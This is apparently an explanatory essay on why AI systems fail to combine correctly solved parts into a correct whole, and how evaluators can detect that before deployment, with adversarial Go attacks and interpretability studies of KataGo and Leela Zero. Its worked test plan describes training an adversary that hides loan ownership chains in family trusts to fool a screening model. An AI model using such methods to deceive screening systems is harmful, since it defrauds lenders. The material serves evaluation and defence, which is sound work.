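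The formula also gives two testable predictions. Doubling the length of a task should square the success rate, so a model that completes 80% of 20-step tasks should complete 64% of 40-step tasks. The task length that a model can complete half the time should always be about 3.1 times the length it can complete 80% of the time.

If success falls faster than a constant error rate per step would predict, the model is doing worse on later steps than on earlier ones. The steps may be interfering with one another, or the model may be less accurate on longer inputs. If success falls more slowly, the model may be correcting its mistakes, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks has the same effect. Suppose the error rate is 1% per step on half the tasks and 10% on the other half. The model then completes 47% of tasks at 20 steps and 34% at 40 steps, whereas squaring the 20-step rate would predict 22%.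 By 40 steps, almost all the successes are on the easy tasks.

Researchers can tell from the success rate on whole tasks that the error rate isn't constant. To find out why, they have to score each step separately and count it as correct if it follows from the step before, even when that earlier step was wrong.

### A model's own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues did this with a task that requires no planning and no outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the first two words are "table" (14) and "river" (−30), the right answers are 14 and then −16.

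They tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But when the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had been constant, that result would imply about 95.5% per turn, well below its near-perfect first turn. Scoring the turns separately confirmed that accuracy fell as the task went on.

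The models also did much better when they only had to look numbers up, or only had to add them. This could mean that they have trouble combining the two operations, although doing both correctly would be less likely than doing either one correctly even if combining them added no difficulty.

Accuracy might fall because the input keeps getting longer, or because earlier mistakes lead to more. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and controlled how many were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length matters. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

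Much larger models, with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the earlier answers were right, but they got worse as more of those answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of learning to predict text, since the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake. They report the same effect in more realistic tests, including one in which a model shops on a simulated website.

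Self-conditioning produces integration failures, because the model fails in a sequence at steps it can do separately. But a misleading record of earlier work causes these failures. Deleting the earlier turns from the prompt reduced the problem, while telling the models to check their answers didn't fully solve it.

Training models to reason at length removed the effect in this task. At turn 100, Qwen3 models with this training were equally accurate whether their earlier answers had all been wrong or all been right. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why the wrong ones did no harm. If so, the protection might not extend to work such as programming, where a model has to build on what it has already written.

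Reasoning also greatly increased how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single turn. Even the largest models that Sinha and colleagues tested couldn't reliably handle more than six without it. GPT-5 with reasoning handled 2,176 at 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the constant-rate formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one mistake in 10,000 steps. But a model can add numbers in separate batches and then combine the totals, so this doesn't show that GPT-5 could follow 2,176 steps that each depend on the last. All of these models date from 2025.

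Models can fail much sooner when they have to find the steps themselves. *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction* (Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim) tested eight reasoning models on logic problems written in the programming language Prolog. The hardest required chains of 22 deductions and filled 62,000 tokens. All eight models' accuracy fell to chance as the chains got longer. A model with 99% accuracy per deduction would complete a chain of 22 about 80% of the time, so small independent errors can't explain the result if the model makes only those 22 deductions. But it may make more, because it might have to try many rules that lead nowhere before it finds the right chain.

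*SokoBench* (Monti, 2026) reports a similar decline on simplified versions of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Performance dropped consistently when the solution took more than 25 moves. Letting the models use a separate planning program helped only modestly. Such a program can find the moves itself if given a correct description of the puzzle, so much of the remaining difficulty was probably in writing that description. Monti suspects that the models have trouble counting characters and keeping track of positions.

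### Tasks that take people a day or more

The best evidence against a general weakness in long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. In early 2025, the best horizon was about an hour.

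If a step takes an expert five minutes, a 27-hour task has 324 steps. Under the constant-rate formula, a model that completes the task half the time makes about one mistake in 470 steps. The model probably makes more mistakes than that and repairs many of them. An agent working on software can run its code, see an error and try again, whereas under the formula the first mistake ruins the task.

The 27-hour figure is less precise than it sounds. METR's updated tests from January 2026 included 31 tasks that would take people at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The same report puts Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729.

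*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

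A system that generally failed to combine its own work would struggle to reach even the low end of that range. But a time horizon has no separate scores for the parts of a task, so we can't calculate an integration shortfall from it. A task can also take a person 27 hours because it has many parts that hardly affect one another.

Models do less well when nobody can check the result automatically. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at designing evaluations. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on that task, while models a year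 earlier had been clearly below it.

Results from inside OpenAI are also uneven. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but it gave no success rate for tasks of that length. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI reported in November that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

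Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same OpenAI report to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what models can do in practice. Naam compares the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time with a METR-style horizon estimated from the same models' scores on other benchmarks. The benchmark estimate is 33 times as long as the real-task length, which Naam's figures imply is only about 12 minutes.

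This differs greatly from a constant error rate, under which a model that completes 46% of three-hour tasks should complete 80% of tasks that take about 50 minutes. The two OpenAI figures may not describe exactly the same tasks and models, but the gap suggests that the kind of task matters a great deal, as well as its length. Agents that succeed at 79% of one kind of work and 25% of another will have a short horizon at 80%, even if they complete many long tasks. Some of the tasks may also have been impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. If more than a fifth of short tasks can't be done, no agent can reach 80% on them.

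None of these results separates integration from the other things that make real work hard, such as vague instructions or missing information. Software allows a more direct comparison between whether a change passes its tests and whether it fits the project. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a brief summary of METR's work, reports that project maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports. Their reasons were poor code quality and breaches of the project's conventions. The tests therefore missed problems with how the changes fitted the project, but the software may still have worked. Stronger evidence would come from projects in which every component passes its own tests but the assembled system fails.

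### What a proof checker does

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

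If independent mistakes occurred at an average rate of one per million lines, the chance of writing all 17 million lines of the proof correctly the first time would be about one in 24 million. The proof therefore shows that a system including Claude can assemble a correct whole from a very large number of parts, but not that Claude rarely makes mistakes.

A proof checker makes this possible because it tests the connections between parts as well as the parts themselves. Suppose one part of a proof establishes a result for every continuous function, and another applies that result to a particular function. Each part may look right on its own. In Lean, the second part must also include a proof that its function is continuous, and if that is missing, the checker rejects the step and reports where the problem is. Once every step and connection has passed, the whole argument is valid. Checking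 the whole proof therefore becomes a long list of local checks, which a model can work through without considering the entire proof at once.

Catching mistakes immediately can also let an unreliable model complete much longer tasks. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing seven steps in a row. If a checker catches every mistake and the model gets three independent tries at each step, it fails only one step in a thousand and has about a 50% chance of completing 693. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that fails once is likely to fail in the same way again, so the gain will usually be smaller.

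The checker handles only part of the integration. It can't suggest which intermediate results would be worth proving or verify that the formal statement expresses what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead of him near the end, so at least some of the planning was human.

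Most work has no automatic checker like Lean. Software tests come closest, but they cover only the cases that someone thought to include. A historian has no program that rejects chapter nine because it relies on a claim that chapter two established only for France. Automatic checking also helps during training, because developers can reward a model for answers that pass. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and it warns that AI progress may not have sped up as much in work where results are harder to check.

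### Several models answering parts of one question

Some AI systems divide a question among several models, each of which receives only its own part. Kotawala studied what happens when the models' answers are probabilities. Suppose one model estimates a 0.6 chance that an event will happen, and another estimates a 0.5 chance that it won't. Either number is reasonable by itself, but together they add up to 1.1, and the laws of probability require them to add up to 1.

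Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, measures such an error as the distance from the quotes to the nearest set of numbers that obeys the laws. For an event with probability a and its negation with probability b, this is

distance = |a + b − 1| / √2

The quotes of 0.6 and 0.5 add up to 1.1, which is 0.1 too much. Taking half of the excess from each gives the nearest coherent pair, 0.55 and 0.45. The distance is 0.1/√2, or about 0.07.

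Incoherent quotes can guarantee a loss. If the system treats its quotes as fair prices for tickets that pay $1, it will pay $0.60 for a ticket on the event and $0.50 for a ticket against it. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the system will get back only $1 of the $1.10 it spent.

The error can be much larger when there are more outcomes. In one example, four models were each given a different sector and asked for the probability that the largest stock market launch by a US AI startup in 2026 would come from it. The sectors were infrastructure, model developers, applications and everything else, so exactly one had to be right. Each model was given only its own question, and their answers added up to 2.5 instead of 1.

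Kotawala proved that consistent components guarantee a consistent whole only if no rule connects questions from different components. If such a rule exists, some set of answers will satisfy every component's own rules but break the rule that connects them. As with the ring in Go, the mistake can't be detected from any single answer.

Kotawala measured how often combining different models' forecasts makes them inconsistent, using 1,876 combinations from four small or older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. Kotawala first adjusted each model's forecasts to be consistent across the whole set of related questions. A program then chose at random which model would answer each question, so any inconsistency came from combining different models' answers. Inconsistency appeared in 94% of the sets of mutually exclusive outcomes, 66% of the pairs of an event and its negation, 43%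 of the questions that joined two events with "or", and 33% of those that joined them with "and".

These rates count any measurable inconsistency, and many were trivial. Among the forecasts whose outcomes were later known, half were within 0.004 of a coherent set. Stronger models made smaller errors, but no less often. With a newer group of models that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 with its reasoning switched off, 97.8% of the sets of mutually exclusive outcomes were still inconsistent, but the average distance fell from 0.118 to 0.072.

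Disagreement between different models explains only part of the problem. When Kotawala instead used four runs of the same model, 22% to 60% of the average distance remained, depending on the kind of question.

Kotawala then tried several repairs on sets of mutually exclusive outcomes:

| Repair | Number of sets | Average distance before | Average distance after | Sets still more than 0.05 away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
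| Give each model web search results | 30 | 0.260 | 0.283 | 87% |
| Tell each model about the full set of outcomes | 30 | 0.260 | 0.066 | 53% |
| Have another model combine the answers | 100 | 0.214 | 0.028 | 15% |
| Calculate the nearest coherent set | 100 | 0.214 | 0 | 0% |

Search results give each model more information about its own question but don't connect that question to the others. The calculation that makes the answers consistent works perfectly and takes about a millisecond. For mutually exclusive outcomes, it usually subtracts the same amount from every probability so that they add up to 1.

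The comparison favours the calculation, because Kotawala gave it the exact rules connecting the questions. In a working system, someone or something would first have to notice that two answers are related. A capable model can apparently do this if it controls the whole process. In another test, a frontier reasoning model could query the other models repeatedly before submitting a final set of probabilities. All 200 of its sets were consistent, although it made nearly seven times as many calls to the other models as the calculation did.

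Inconsistent answers also do less harm than their frequency suggests. Kotawala simulated bettors who divided their money among the outcomes in proportion to the system's quotes, with and without the repair. Without it, they had about 11% less money on the winning outcome, a loss of 0.115 nats (a logarithmic unit) per bet. When bettors made the quotes consistent themselves before betting, the loss fell to 0.006 nats, or about 0.6%. Consistent forecasts can still be badly wrong, and the repair didn't measurably improve accuracy for questions joined by "or".

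## Which tests could find the weakness before deployment?

Most tests draw their cases from normal use, so they can easily miss a structure that rarely occurs in normal use. If the structure appears in one case in 1,000, the chance that n random cases all lack it is 0.999^n, which is 37% for 1,000 cases and 5% for 3,000. These are also the chances of missing the weakness if the system fails whenever the structure appears. If it fails only a third of the time, a tester needs about 9,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

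A single failure is also easy to overlook. In a test of 3,000 cases, it lowers the score by 0.03 percentage points, far less than most systems lose to ordinary mistakes. But an opponent who knows about the weakness can exploit it in every game.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of a misleading score. In its version of Connect-4, two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full, and a move is legal if its column still has room. With columns 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. The program would get a nearly perfect score on a test that counts legal moves, even though it keeps no record of the board.

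Better tests choose their cases deliberately. They differ in what the tester has to know or control beforehand.

| Method | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component and composite tests on the same items | A task with parts that have known answers | Wrong answers to the whole despite correct parts | Structures absent from the items |
| Minimal pairs | A small edit that changes the global property | Reliance on a local rule | Properties nobody thought to edit |
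| Entailed held-out facts | Control over the training data | Failure to learn what the training facts imply | Trouble combining facts in the prompt |
| Supplied evidence | The relevant passages | Errors that remain when nothing has to be found | Trouble deciding what is relevant |
| Consistency checks | A rule that connects several answers | Contradictions, even if nobody knows the right answer | Mistakes that agree with one another |
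| World-model tests | All the states and rules of the domain | Different treatment of equivalent situations | Anything the listed rules leave out |
| Trained adversaries | Many trials and an automatic score | Weaknesses nobody had thought of | Weaknesses the adversary's training doesn't reach |

### Testing the parts and the whole together

A matched test has questions about the parts and the whole of the same item, so the tester never compares the parts of easy items with the wholes of hard ones. The usual score is the integration shortfall. If a fixed rule determines how the parts combine, a program can instead apply the rule to the model's answers about the parts, and the tester can compare the result with the model's direct answer about the whole.

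*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) makes this comparison for ratings of how likely a medical study is to be biased. The assessment has five domains, each with its own questions and a rule for turning the answers into a rating. In the second domain, GPT-5.1's direct rating was wrong in 196 cases where the rule gave the right one, and right in 91 where the rule gave the wrong one. Nine of the ten models did worse in this domain with direct ratings than with the rule.

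The other domains showed the opposite pattern for GPT-5.1. In the fifth domain, its direct rating was right and the rule's was wrong in 384 cases, and the reverse was true in 11. One wrong answer about a part can change the rule's result, but may not affect a direct judgment. GPT-5.1's direct ratings did better than the rule across the five domains combined, so a single overall score would have hidden the 196 apparent integration failures in the second domain.

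Minimal pairs, which are two inputs that differ by one small edit, help show which feature of the input causes an error. Wang and colleagues made one by recolouring a single stone to break a ring of stones. The outcome stayed almost the same, so the Go program KataGo's evaluation should have too. In other pairs, the edit should change the answer. The tester should then give credit only if the model gets both versions right, because a model that always answers "safe" will get half the individual questions right but none of the pairs.

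The edit may also reveal the answer by making the input look odd. A third version, with an equally small edit that does not change the global property, can test for this.

### Withholding facts and supplying them

Developers control the training data, so they can withhold a fact that follows from the rest and later ask the model about it. It is hard to make sure that the fact does follow. Detkov and Thomson withheld a transition only if every world that fitted the remaining transitions and the constraint also contained it. They also searched each artificial world for accidental constraints and discarded any world that had one.

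A test like this also needs a baseline for simple guessing. In a virtual room, Detkov and Thomson's models with ordinary training predicted about half of the withheld views. A program that only shifted the current picture and chose the closest match got 41% to 44%, so the models' score alone doesn't show partial understanding. When numbered positions replaced the pictures, the models' score fell to zero.

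Outside testers can rarely use this method on a commercial model, because they can't check that a fact was missing from its training data. They can more easily supply the relevant evidence in the prompt. When Ren and colleagues did this, GPT-5.4 combined facts from several conversations perfectly, but it got only 76% right when the question was about something that had changed four times, such as a user's favourite fruit. It can't have made those errors by failing to find the right conversation, although it may have misread some of the pictures in the prompt. The researchers also checked for guessing by removing the pictures, which cut its overall score from 93% to below 2%.

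### When nobody knows the right answer

All of these tests need an answer key, and nobody may be able to write one for a superhuman system. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed looking for answers that can't all be right. They found that a chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent boards. GPT-4 forecast that a sports record would get better and then worse, which is impossible for a record. An AI judge assigned bail to a defendant only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

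Kotawala's measurements of incoherent probabilities are a later example of the same idea. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) automates such checks for ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The model names the concept behind a benchmark question, then a program runs several tests based on that concept and records whether the model's responses are consistent.

In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) tried to identify which changes in wording cause contradictions. They wrote 350 logic questions and reworded each in four ways. One question gives the premises that the ground is wet if it is raining, and that it is raining. The basic version asks whether the ground is wet, and a reworded version asks whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the basic questions correctly,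 but it answered all five versions correctly for only 60.3% of the questions.

The model was right 98.7% of the time when the rewording only put the question in the passive voice, so not every change in wording confuses it. It was right 84.6% of the time with a double negative and 72.4% with a contrapositive, which turns "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". The success rates for the four most common rewordings multiply to about 57%, so independent errors on harder questions are enough to explain the low score.

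More reasoning had mixed effects. It raised GPT-5.4-mini's score on whole groups of questions to 85.4% but left the larger GPT-5.4 at 86.6%. GPT-5.4 improved from 50% to 94% on nested negatives but fell from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some". It answered 119 of those 250 questions with "Cannot be determined", and Gu and Chen marked all 119 answers wrong. Some may be defensible. In modern logic, "all unicorns have horns" doesn't imply that some unicorns have horns, because there may be no unicorns.

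Checking only whether a model's answers agree with one another would avoid arguments about the answer key, but a model could pass by answering "Cannot be determined" every time. Similarly, rotating a Go board shouldn't change who is winning, but an engine that rates a doomed ring of stones as safe in every orientation would pass that check.

### Does a model know that two routes end at the same place?

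Vafa and colleagues developed a stricter test for domains where the tester knows all the rules. Their main example used taxi rides in Manhattan, and they represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 links. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained transformers to predict the next direction without showing them a map.

The models performed very well by ordinary standards. Almost all their predicted turns were legal, and 96% to 99% of their routes between new pairs of points were valid. A model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

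The stricter test combines a compression test and a distinction test. Suppose one taxi goes north and then east, another goes east and then north, and both reach the same corner on the way to the same destination. Any directions that are legal for one are also legal for the other. The compression test samples plausible continuations of the first route from the model and checks whether the model gives every turn in them a probability above 1% after the second route. The distinction test starts from two different situations and checks whether the model identifies continuations that are legal in only one of them.

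The test covers whole sequences of moves because two situations can allow the same next move and still differ later. In one pair of Connect-4 boards, a sequence must have at least four moves to be legal on only one board. About 8.8 × 10^27 sequences of 29 moves are legal on both.

Vafa and colleagues compared models trained on three kinds of route. They also tested detours, in which each turn had some chance of being replaced by the legal turn to which the model assigned the lowest probability. The last column gives the share of routes that stayed valid when that chance was 10%.

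| Training routes | Compression | Distinguishing continuations recognized | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 6% |
| Shortest, with random variation in street lengths | 5% | 24% | 4% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The random-walk model was much more robust, but with a 75% chance of a detour at each turn, only 51% of its routes were valid. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by 6,400 of its routes. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate produced a much more accurate map, so random errors alone didn't seem to explain the map's flaws.

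The tests also revealed differences between models of the board game Othello that looked alike on ordinary measures. A model trained on championship games failed to treat most equivalent openings alike and performed badly when the researchers forced unexpected moves, while one trained on artificial games did well on both. Most of the language models solved logic puzzles about three people in three seats well, but all did poorly on the compression and distinction tests. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution but scored only 21% on compression. The best of these older models, Qwen 1.5 110B, scored 53%.

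A compression score can exaggerate the problem, because one bad continuation is enough to fail a pair of routes. With 30 continuations per pair, a model that had an independent 97.7% chance of handling each one correctly would pass only half the pairs. The random-walk model's score of 50% is therefore compatible with a fairly low error rate per continuation.

The compression score also depends on the length of the ride. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) kept pairs of routes fixed and moved the destination farther away. The random-walk model's score fell from 98.3% to 16.7%, although its internal state still identified the correct shared intersection in 99.8% of cases. Long rides were also unlike the training rides, which had started nine moves from their destinations, while the pairs of points used to reconstruct the map were typically 32 moves apart.

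Vafa and colleagues' test found a real fault, since the model made illegal moves on long rides, but a low score didn't show that the model had confused the two routes. Testers can reduce this ambiguity by reporting results at several lengths and adding an equally long task that doesn't depend on the global property.

More training also helps. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained models on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. Ordinary training gave a compression score of 65%. Also training the model to predict its own next internal state raised the score to 71% and the share of valid routes under frequent random detours from 85% to 95%. Their pairs of points differed from those of Vafa and colleagues, so only comparisons between their own models are reliable.

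These tests need a complete list of states and rules, which exists for a street map but not for a novel or a legal dispute. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a later paper by Vafa and others, instead examines how a model extrapolates from a small amount of new data. A model trained on planetary orbits predicted the planets' paths very well, but when the researchers used it to predict forces, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity. The tester still has to know the correct law to compare it with the one the model's answers imply.

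### Searching for an unknown weakness

All these methods require someone to guess first which global property matters. An adversary can find a weakness without that guess, as Wang and colleagues' adversary did with rings, but training it requires a huge number of games and an automatic way to tell who won.

The result means little unless the tester states the adversary's compute budget, because an attacker with enough compute could train a better Go player. The pass trick took 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of KataGo's training compute, while the ring attack took up to 14%. A tester who stopped at 1% would have found the pass trick but probably missed the ring attack.

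Tseng and colleagues suggest three standards for a robust Go program. It shouldn't make game-losing blunders that a person would avoid, training an adversary to beat it should take a lot of compute, and extra search should efficiently overcome its weaknesses. Developers can report the second standard as a number. For example, the adversary that exploited bamboo joints took less than 5% of the compute used to train the network it attacked.

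Beating one adversary doesn't show that a system would beat the next, as KataGo's developers found after training it on rings. Even a new adversary's failure is weak evidence that the system is robust. In three of Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of attack and defence, the adversary did fairly poorly against the network it was training to beat. Those three networks looked more robust, but the final adversary beat all of them, and the researchers concluded that the three earlier adversaries had got stuck during training. A failed attack shows only that one training method found no weakness within its training budget. Several attempts from different starting points would be better evidence.

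### A worked test plan

Suppose a bank wants to use a language model to screen business loans. A second company guarantees each loan, and the model has to determine whether this guarantor is independent of the borrower. If the borrower owns the guarantor, both may fail together, so the guarantee is worth little.

The bank first asks what the model could get wrong while still handling nearly every application correctly. It suspects that the model follows a local rule, such as treating companies as independent if they share no name, address or director. The rule fails when the borrower owns company A, A owns B, B owns C, and C owns the guarantor. Each link is in a different filing, so no single document shows that the borrower and guarantor are connected. About one real application in 1,000 has such a chain, but a dishonest borrower has a reason to create one.

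The bank builds 200 applications with a complete chain, each containing 30 documents. It makes a twin of each in which one filing names a different owner, so the chain is broken. It then tests the parts and the whole on the same applications:

| Test | Correct |
|---|---|
| Name the owner in each of the four filings, asked separately (all four right) | 98% |
| Say whether four listed links connect the companies | 98% |
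| Judge the full application, chain complete | 67% |
| Judge the full application, chain broken | 97% |
| Judge from the four relevant filings alone, chain complete | 72% |
| Name the guarantor's direct owner, given the full application | 99% |
| Judge the full application with twice the output limit, chain complete | 68% |
| Judge the full application after writing out the chain of owners, chain complete | 93% |

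Multiplying the component scores gives an expected accuracy of 0.98 × 0.98, or 96%. The model scores 67% on complete chains, which is 29 points lower, with a margin of error of about seven points. The bank also checks each application separately. The model got every part right in 190 of the 200 applications but still misjudged 60 of those, so the result doesn't depend on multiplying averages.

The high score on broken chains means that the model usually answers "independent" there, as the suspected rule predicts. Length explains little of the shortfall, since removing 26 irrelevant documents adds only five points. If the model finds each owner 99% of the time in the full application, it should find all four about 96% of the time, so lookup errors would also explain little. Doubling the output limit makes almost no difference. Asking the model to write out the chain raises the score considerably,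 which suggests that it can trace ownership but usually doesn't unless the prompt asks for it.

The bank adds that instruction to the prompt. Complete chains are so rare that the model would score about 97% on a random sample of past applications both before and after the change. An ordinary test like this would have missed both the fault and the improvement.

Next, the bank trains another model, the adversary, to write applications that fool the improved system. A program generates each one from an ownership record, so the bank always knows the right answer. Within a budget of 50,000 applications, the adversary learns to run the ownership chain through a family trust, and the system misses 58% of new cases of this kind. The bank adds trusts to the instructions and trains two new adversaries from scratch with the same budget. Neither finds a kind of application that the system misses more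 than 10% of the time.

The bank can report that result along with the budget, but it can't conclude that no other structure would work. It could also have the model extract only the ownership links and let a short program trace them. The program would follow every chain of extracted links to its end, but it would still depend on the model to recognize a trust as an owner.

### What developers publish

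OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) groups its capability tests by type of risk, including biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has sections on jailbreaks, health, hallucinations and monitoring the model's reasoning. Some of its tests involve an active opponent, such as simulated adversarial users in conversations about mental health. None of these headings refers to comparing a model's performance on subproblems with its performance on the whole task, though individual tests may include such a comparison.

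Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) highlights successes on large composite tasks. The model helped engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and it formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. These are examples of integration, but successes alone can't show how often a model fails at a task after mastering its parts.

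Developers who already test models on multi-step tasks could measure this weakness with little extra work. They would also test the model on each step separately, using the same items, and report how often it got every step right but the whole task wrong.

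## Could a look inside the network reveal the weakness?

Behavioural tests measure only what a system does. Researchers can also record a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, and try to work out what procedure it is using. They would succeed if they could predict a class of failures from the activations before anyone had seen the network fail. Explaining a known failure is much easier, because the researcher already knows which inputs to compare.

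*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a similar standard for what it calls a mechanistic explanation. The explanation must name internal variables, trace how they cause the behaviour, and make predictions about new examples. Researchers must also be able to test it by changing those variables.

### What changes when a ring closes

Wang and colleagues looked inside KataGo's 2022 network using four pairs of nearly identical positions. In two pairs, the ring was doomed, and recolouring one or two stones broke it without changing who was winning. In the third, the ring was alive, and moving one stone by one point opened it. The fourth pair was a control, in which the ring was already broken and the edit changed nothing important. The network evaluated every position without search.

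The network has about 40 layers with 256 channels each. A channel is a map of the board with one number for each point. For a pair taken from a real game, the maps at layer 25 looked much the same whether the ring was closed or broken. At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the entire board, most clearly those labelled M4 and K15. The same two stood out in the other doomed pair and, more faintly, in the pair with the living ring, but not in the control pair.

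The researchers then compared nine versions of KataGo on a single position, the doomed ring from the real game. The last two versions had trained on ring positions, and they differed from the 2022 network much more than the others did. The difference was small up to about layer 11 and became pronounced around layer 21. At layer 26, the version with the most ring training differed from the 2022 network mainly in channels M4 and K15. Ring training had changed these channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did.

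Two such different comparisons are unlikely to have picked out the same channels by chance, but neither shows that the channels cause the mistake. KataGo rates the closed ring and its broken twin very differently, so something in its later layers must differ between them, whatever procedure it uses. A channel that carried only the network's estimate of who is ahead would also change across the whole board, and it would change again once training had corrected the estimate. The control pair can't rule this out, because its edit should not have changed the network's estimate. A better control would be a pair with no ring in which a small edit does change who is winning. If M4 and K15 differed there too, they would probably have little to do with rings in particular.

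Wang and colleagues also caution that layer 26 may not be the root of the problem, since the networks already diverge several layers earlier. They suggest intervening on the channels but report no such experiments. The obvious experiment is to run KataGo on the closed ring, overwrite M4 and K15 with their values from the broken ring, and see whether its evaluation becomes correct. If it did, the misjudgment would have to pass through those channels. This still wouldn't show how the earlier layers produce the misjudgment, or whether they count liberties again on every lap of the ring, as Wu suspects.

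Another study, *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023), broke KataGo's evaluations down into contributions from combinations of stones. Relatively few combinations mattered, but most of those involved many stones, which makes it hard to derive a simple rule from them.

### Overwriting parts of Leela Zero

In *Inside the Mind of a Superhuman Go Model*, Du (2023) did carry out interventions, but on a different engine, Leela Zero. The problem was also different: how the engine reads ladders, the diagonal chases across the board. KataGo would have been a poor subject because hand-written code gives it the answer.

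Du made 50 pairs of boards in which Black could continue a ladder. The boards in each pair were identical except that one had an extra white stone in the ladder's path, which would let White escape. Leela Zero's network gave the ladder move a typical probability of 39.7% without that stone and 3.4% with it. Du then ran the network on the boards without the stone, but overwrote some of its activations with those from the matching boards. This technique is called activation patching, and Du measured its effect as

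effect = (patched − without stone) / (with stone − without stone)

where each term is the average logarithm of the ladder move's probability. An effect of 0% means that the patch did nothing, and 100% means that it did as much as adding the real stone.

Du patched only channel 118 in the first five layers, changing 1,805 numbers, and this had an effect of 79.9%. That corresponds to a typical probability of about 5.6% for the ladder move, close to the 3.4% with a real stone. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%. The information appeared in channel 118 almost as early as it could have travelled there from the extra stone.

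This shows cause and effect, which the KataGo comparison doesn't, but much of the algorithm remains unexplained. When Du moved a black stone to remove the ladder, the network's preferred moves changed completely while channel 118 hardly changed. The channel seems to respond to a stone in the way, and some other part of the network must recognize the ladder. Du also identified 154 earlier components that help form the channel's signal, but together they reproduced only about 40% of its effect.

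The experiment used ladders of only two starting lengths, because the network was much less accurate on shorter and longer ones. Du found that weakness by running the network, but an explanation of how channel 118 forms might have made it predictable.

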